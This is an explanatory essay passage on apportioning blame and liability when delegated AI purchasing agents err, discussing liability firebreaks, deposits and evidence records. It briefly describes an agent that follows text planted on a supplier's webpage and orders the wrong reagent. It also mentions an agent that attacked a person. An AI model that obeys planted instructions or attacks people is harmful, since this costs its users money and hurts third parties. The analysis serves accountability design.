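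Chockler and Halpern define degree of blame separately from degree of responsibility. A person's degree of blame is their degree of responsibility averaged over the situations they thought possible. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner and only one has live bullets, but none of them knows which one. The marksman with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

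Suppose the laboratory's technician, while setting up A, thought there was a 5% chance that both sub-agents would spend close to their limits. The technician's degree of blame for the overspend would be 0.05, while a colleague who had never considered the possibility would have a degree of blame of zero. A court would be reluctant to excuse the colleague for this, and under negligence rules it would ask what a reasonable person in that job should have foreseen. The calculation is still a useful check on intuition, especially for finding choices that mattered in combination, but somebody has to decide which choices to include and what each person ought to have known.

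### Liability firebreaks

Long chains of agents make it harder to find anyone who ought to have known. Tomašev and colleagues start from the usual rule for subcontractors, under which each party answers to the one that hired it for the whole task, including the parts it passed on. If a sub-agent run by another firm fails, the customer claims from the agent it dealt with, and that agent's side tries to recover the money from the firm that ran the sub-agent.

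This works for a builder and a plumber, who know each other and can inspect the work. In a long enough chain of agents, the user can't reasonably check what the last agent did, and each agent may carry out, without examining it, any instruction that doesn't break a clear rule. Tomašev and colleagues call this range of instructions a "zone of indifference". A small misunderstanding within it can grow at every step.

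One proposed remedy is a "liability firebreak", a point set in the contracts at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down the chain, in effect insuring the user, or stop and ask the human principal to renew its authority. The proposal includes stricter firebreaks for actions that can't be undone, such as a financial trade.

An agent has no money and cannot legally owe any, so its operator has to accept the risk. In Dana's laboratory, a firebreak between A and C would not shift the risk, because the laboratory runs both. If C belonged to an outside buying service, the firebreak could shift the risk to that service, which might accept it for a fee. If one order in 100 went wrong and the average order was €580, the service's expected cost would be €5.80 an order, before any other costs. If the service didn't want the risk, C would have to ask Dana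 before buying.

Tomašev and colleagues also suggest a deposit that the agent's side loses if the work is bad. The buyer can challenge the result within a set period by putting up a matching deposit, and if software can't settle the dispute, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides. A deposit of €600 would cover the wrong reagent but not a €20,000 experiment that the reagent ruined. If Dana discovered the mistake after the challenge period ended, the service would lose reputation but no money.

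Going back to the principal has a weakness too. If every agent in a long chain did this, Dana would face a stream of requests about decisions she could barely follow. She would approve most of them and take on the liability each time, so the firebreak would create another moral crumple zone. Firebreaks are more promising where the party that accepts liability can also reduce the risk, as a buying service could by screening suppliers' pages for planted text. Tomašev and colleagues propose firebreaks as a design idea and don't test them on a working market of agents.

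### Would anyone still need the records?

If a person or company must always answer, it may seem unnecessary to record which agent did what. The supplier can bill the laboratory and leave it to sort out its own affairs. The Canadian tribunal needed to know only that Air Canada's chatbot gave wrong advice on the airline's website and that the customer relied on it, not how the chatbot produced that advice.

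The objection holds for a customer or supplier who deals with one clearly identified company. But the company often can't be identified, as Shambaugh found when an agent with an anonymous operator attacked him. And even if "a person always answers", we still need to know which person. For C's order there are at least five candidates, and different evidence points to each.

| Who might bear the loss | What would point to them | Evidence |
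|---|---|---|
| Dana | She asked for the wrong item, or turned off an approval the laboratory required | Her instruction and the history of C's settings |
| The laboratory, as operator | It let C buy from unvetted pages with no check on the item | C's configuration and permissions |
| The model's developer | The model followed planted text that its developer had promised it would resist | Model version, prompt, response and the developer's claims |
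| The supplier | It planted the text, or knew about it and left it up | A dated copy of the page and any warnings it received |
| Whoever planted the text | They added it to the supplier's page | The page's edit history and login records |

On these facts, the laboratory would probably have to pay the supplier and could then try to recover the money. Its best claim is against the person who planted the text, if anyone can find them. A claim against the developer would depend heavily on the contract, and would be stronger if the developer had promised that the model would resist prompt injection than if it had only given a general warning that models can make mistakes. Dana only delegated a routine purchase within her budget, but the laboratory might still decide that she should have named a catalogue number.

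The answer is different for the overspend, even though it arose from the same two orders. Each supplier accepted an order within a valid limit, so the laboratory would owe both of them. The fault was letting A commit the same money twice, which is the operator's responsibility or, if A came as a finished product, possibly its vendor's. If the supplier takes back C's wrong goods, the total falls to €500 and the overspend disappears, but the fault in A's budgeting remains and could cost far more next time.

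How much evidence is needed also depends on the law. Rules based on fault require a lot, because investigators must establish what each party knew and could have done. A rule that assigns responsibility in advance requires much less. Britain's law on self-driving cars generally protects the person in the driving seat from prosecution for how the car drives itself, while the company behind the system can face regulatory penalties such as fines. To decide whether that person is protected, an investigator mainly has to establish whether the car was in self-driving mode. Lawmakers could go further with AI agents that make purchases and require the operator to pay for every wrong order. That would be quick and cheap for customers, but operators would still want records to recover their losses from suppliers and developers. They might also charge careful users for careless users' mistakes if they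 couldn't tell the two groups apart.

Small losses may not justify any of this. If an accountant at the laboratory costs €50 an hour, spending two hours tracing the €80 overspend would cost €100. The laboratory would do better to absorb the loss and change how A divides the budget.
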